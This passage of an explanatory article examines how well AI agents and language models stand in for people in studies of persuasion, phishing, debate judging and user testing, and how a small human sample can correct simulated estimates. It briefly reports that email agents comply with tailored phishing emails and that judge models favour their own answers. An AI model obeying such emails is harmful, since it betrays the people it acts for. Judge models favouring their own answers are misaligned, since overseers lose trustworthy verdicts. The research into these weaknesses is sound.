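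The researchers also built a simulated listener with an explicit network of related beliefs, which a program updates after each argument. Repetition ranked last of the six persuaders with this listener, but second with the ordinary language model. A developer looking for the most manipulative system would therefore get a different answer depending on which stand-in they used.

The listener with the belief network seems more realistic, and a language model that read the conversations rated it about as human-like as real people. But when Moore and colleagues used both models to predict particular people's beliefs after a conversation, the belief-network listener had an average error of 0.143, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary model. Two stand-ins can predict people's final beliefs almost equally well and still imply different things about what persuades people.

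An agent's susceptibility to phishing depends heavily on its instructions and on the emails used to test it. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites studies in which about 9% to 20% of people fell for simulated phishing, and reports that email agents can fail more than 97% of the time under some instructions. In *AgentPhishing* (2026), six agents complied with none of the phishing emails from public collections, but some complied when the researchers tailored the emails to the agents. By choosing the emails and instructions, a tester could probably find an agent that fails as often as people do, but would learn nothing about people from the match.

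These studies are also valuable for protecting the agents themselves. The agents handle email on people's behalf, so criminals will target them directly. A company that tests its email agent for this purpose doesn't need it to resemble a person.

### Judging a debate

Debate is one proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. To test whether debate would help people, researchers often use language models as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites evidence that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time. It also lists some of their biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers they wrote themselves.

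One comparison supports using models as judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people and language models answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. These were their success rates with no help, with one adviser arguing for a single answer, and with a debate:

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
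| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A researcher who tested only language models would have underestimated people's accuracy but would have ranked the three methods correctly. The ranking plausibly has the same cause for human and model judges, since neither could read the passage and both could learn about it from the debate.

The results are less consistent when the debaters have no information that the judges lack. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered a broader range of tasks than the earlier study and reached different conclusions. Debate didn't reliably help the judges in this setting.

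*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't help. Debate also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn than people did. Even when Carro and colleagues gave models mistaken beliefs to start with, debate brought no comparable improvement in most cases.

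The researchers then tested ways to combine judgments within groups of people and groups of models. The best method for people, a weighted vote, raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method significantly improved the accuracy of groups of models. A researcher who tested these methods only on models might have abandoned one that works well for people.

### What a poor match is still good for

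AI agents can be useful stand-ins even if they fail at a different rate from people. Suppose a designer has 500 versions of a page and agents fall for 40 of them. The designer can then test those 40 on people, and even if only 15 mislead anyone, the agents have saved a lot of work. Guo and colleagues suggested this kind of use, with designers running agents on pages before release. Li and colleagues think simulated users can help experts think of possible problems, because each idea only has to be believable enough to check.

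However, nobody checks the other 460 versions. If people skip the terms and agents always read them, agents will pass every page whose only fault is that people don't read the terms. An agent's failure is therefore worth investigating, but its success is weak evidence that a page is safe. Similarly, simulated customers who give all their details at once will seldom reveal that an agent handles missing information badly.

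Ranking designs requires more of the stand-in. Its error rates can all be wrong, but they must put the designs in the same order as people's error rates do. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found, encouragingly, that some models agreed with human raters of debate speeches about as well as the raters agreed with one another, though strong models tended to give lower scores. GPT-4 also predicted the relative size of effects in survey experiments well. In the experiments on persuasion and privacy, however, the order depended on the stand-in or on how the researchers described it. Rankings should be more reliable when the designs differ in something that affects people and agents for the same reason, such as how visible they make a fee.

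### Checking a stand-in against people

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use simulated customers to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes both easy and hard tasks. Developers should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Repeating the simulation with reworded instructions, as Gao and colleagues did with their game, can also show whether a result depends on the wording.

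Such a check needs a baseline to compare the stand-in with, and Wang and Hu used two good ones. One was how closely a second group of people would probably match the first, much like the baseline in *CogGym*. The other was a simple guess that required no simulation. A stand-in that is no more accurate than the guess isn't worth using, however cheap it is.

A small human sample can also correct a large simulated one, using statistical methods of the kind that Broska and colleagues and Hullman and colleagues describe. In a simple version, researchers run a matching simulation for each person in the sample and then run many more simulations without human counterparts. They estimate the human failure rate like this:

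estimate = *S*(all) + [*H*(sample) − *S*(sample)]

*S*(all) is the failure rate among all the agents, *H*(sample) is the rate among the people, and *S*(sample) is the rate among those people's simulated counterparts. Suppose the hypothetical regulator tests the clearer wording on 2,000 agents and 100 people. If 32% of the people fail but only 8% of the agents do, both overall and among the people's counterparts, the estimate is 8% + (32% − 8%) = 32%. The agents' failure rate was far too low, but the correction removes that error if the 100 people are a fair sample of the public.

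Of course, the 100 people would have given her the same 32% without any agents. What the simulations can add is precision, and the gain depends on how well they predict individual people. If researchers give the simulated responses the best possible weight and have an almost unlimited supply of them, *n* people provide as much precision as this many people would on their own:

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between people's responses and those of their simulated counterparts. At a correlation of 0.8, 100 people are worth 278. MiniMax-M2.5's verdicts on the ChangeMyView replies correlated with the posters' at only about 0.13, which would make 100 people worth 102. Its almost perfect match in overall rate doesn't raise this number, because the formula depends only on how well a simulation predicts which people will respond in which way.

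The correction also applies only to the conditions in which people took part. Suppose the regulator had tested her 100 people on the original page alone. She would have found that 40% of both people and agents failed, and concluded that no correction was needed. She would then have used the agents' 8% failure rate as her estimate for people on the new wording, when the true figure is 32%. Testing 10,000 people on the original page would make her more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

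Researchers sometimes extend results in a similar way. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge debates about COVID-19, then used only language models to check whether the findings held for claims about the climate. That is a reasonable secondary check, and the two subjects may be similar enough for it to work. But the human results on COVID-19 can't establish that models and people would respond alike to climate debates, unless there is reason to think both respond to the same features of a debate.

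The regulator can reduce this risk without a much larger study. If she records whether each person and each agent opened the terms, she will find that 32 of the 40 people who failed never did, compared with 8 of the 40 agents who failed. She would then know, before testing any remedy, that clearer wording needs a trial on people. If the records were similar, she would have more reason to trust the agents, though she should still test the final version on a few dozen people in case they differ from the agents in ways she didn't record.

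How close a match she needs depends on what she wants to use the agents for:

| Use | What has to match | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agents that will act for people | Nothing, because the agents are the real users | Good. Tests on email agents have exposed faults in the agents themselves. |
| Finding possible failures to check on people | Some of the failures | Reasonable for generating leads, but simulated customers and patients hide many human failures. |
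| Ranking designs | The order of the effects | Mixed. People and models ranked debate above a single adviser in 2024, but the order of Moore and colleagues' persuaders changed with the stand-in. |
| Estimating how often people fail | The rate, in the same conditions and for each group of people | Weak. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent's success rate was up to 14 points too high with simulated customers, and reliance rates were off by 22.5 points or more in Wang and Hu's main comparison. |
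| Replacing human judges | The verdicts on individual cases, and how arguments change them | Mixed. Some models agree well with human raters, but debate helped people more consistently than models in Carro and colleagues' experiments. |
| Making a small human study more precise | Individual responses, in the conditions under study | Sound in principle, but the gain is tiny when the correlation is as low as it was on ChangeMyView. |
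| Approving a remedy without testing it on people | The response to the remedy, which usually requires the same causes of failure | Poor. Some simulations reversed known effects on privacy, and failed customer-service conversations had different causes with people and with models. |
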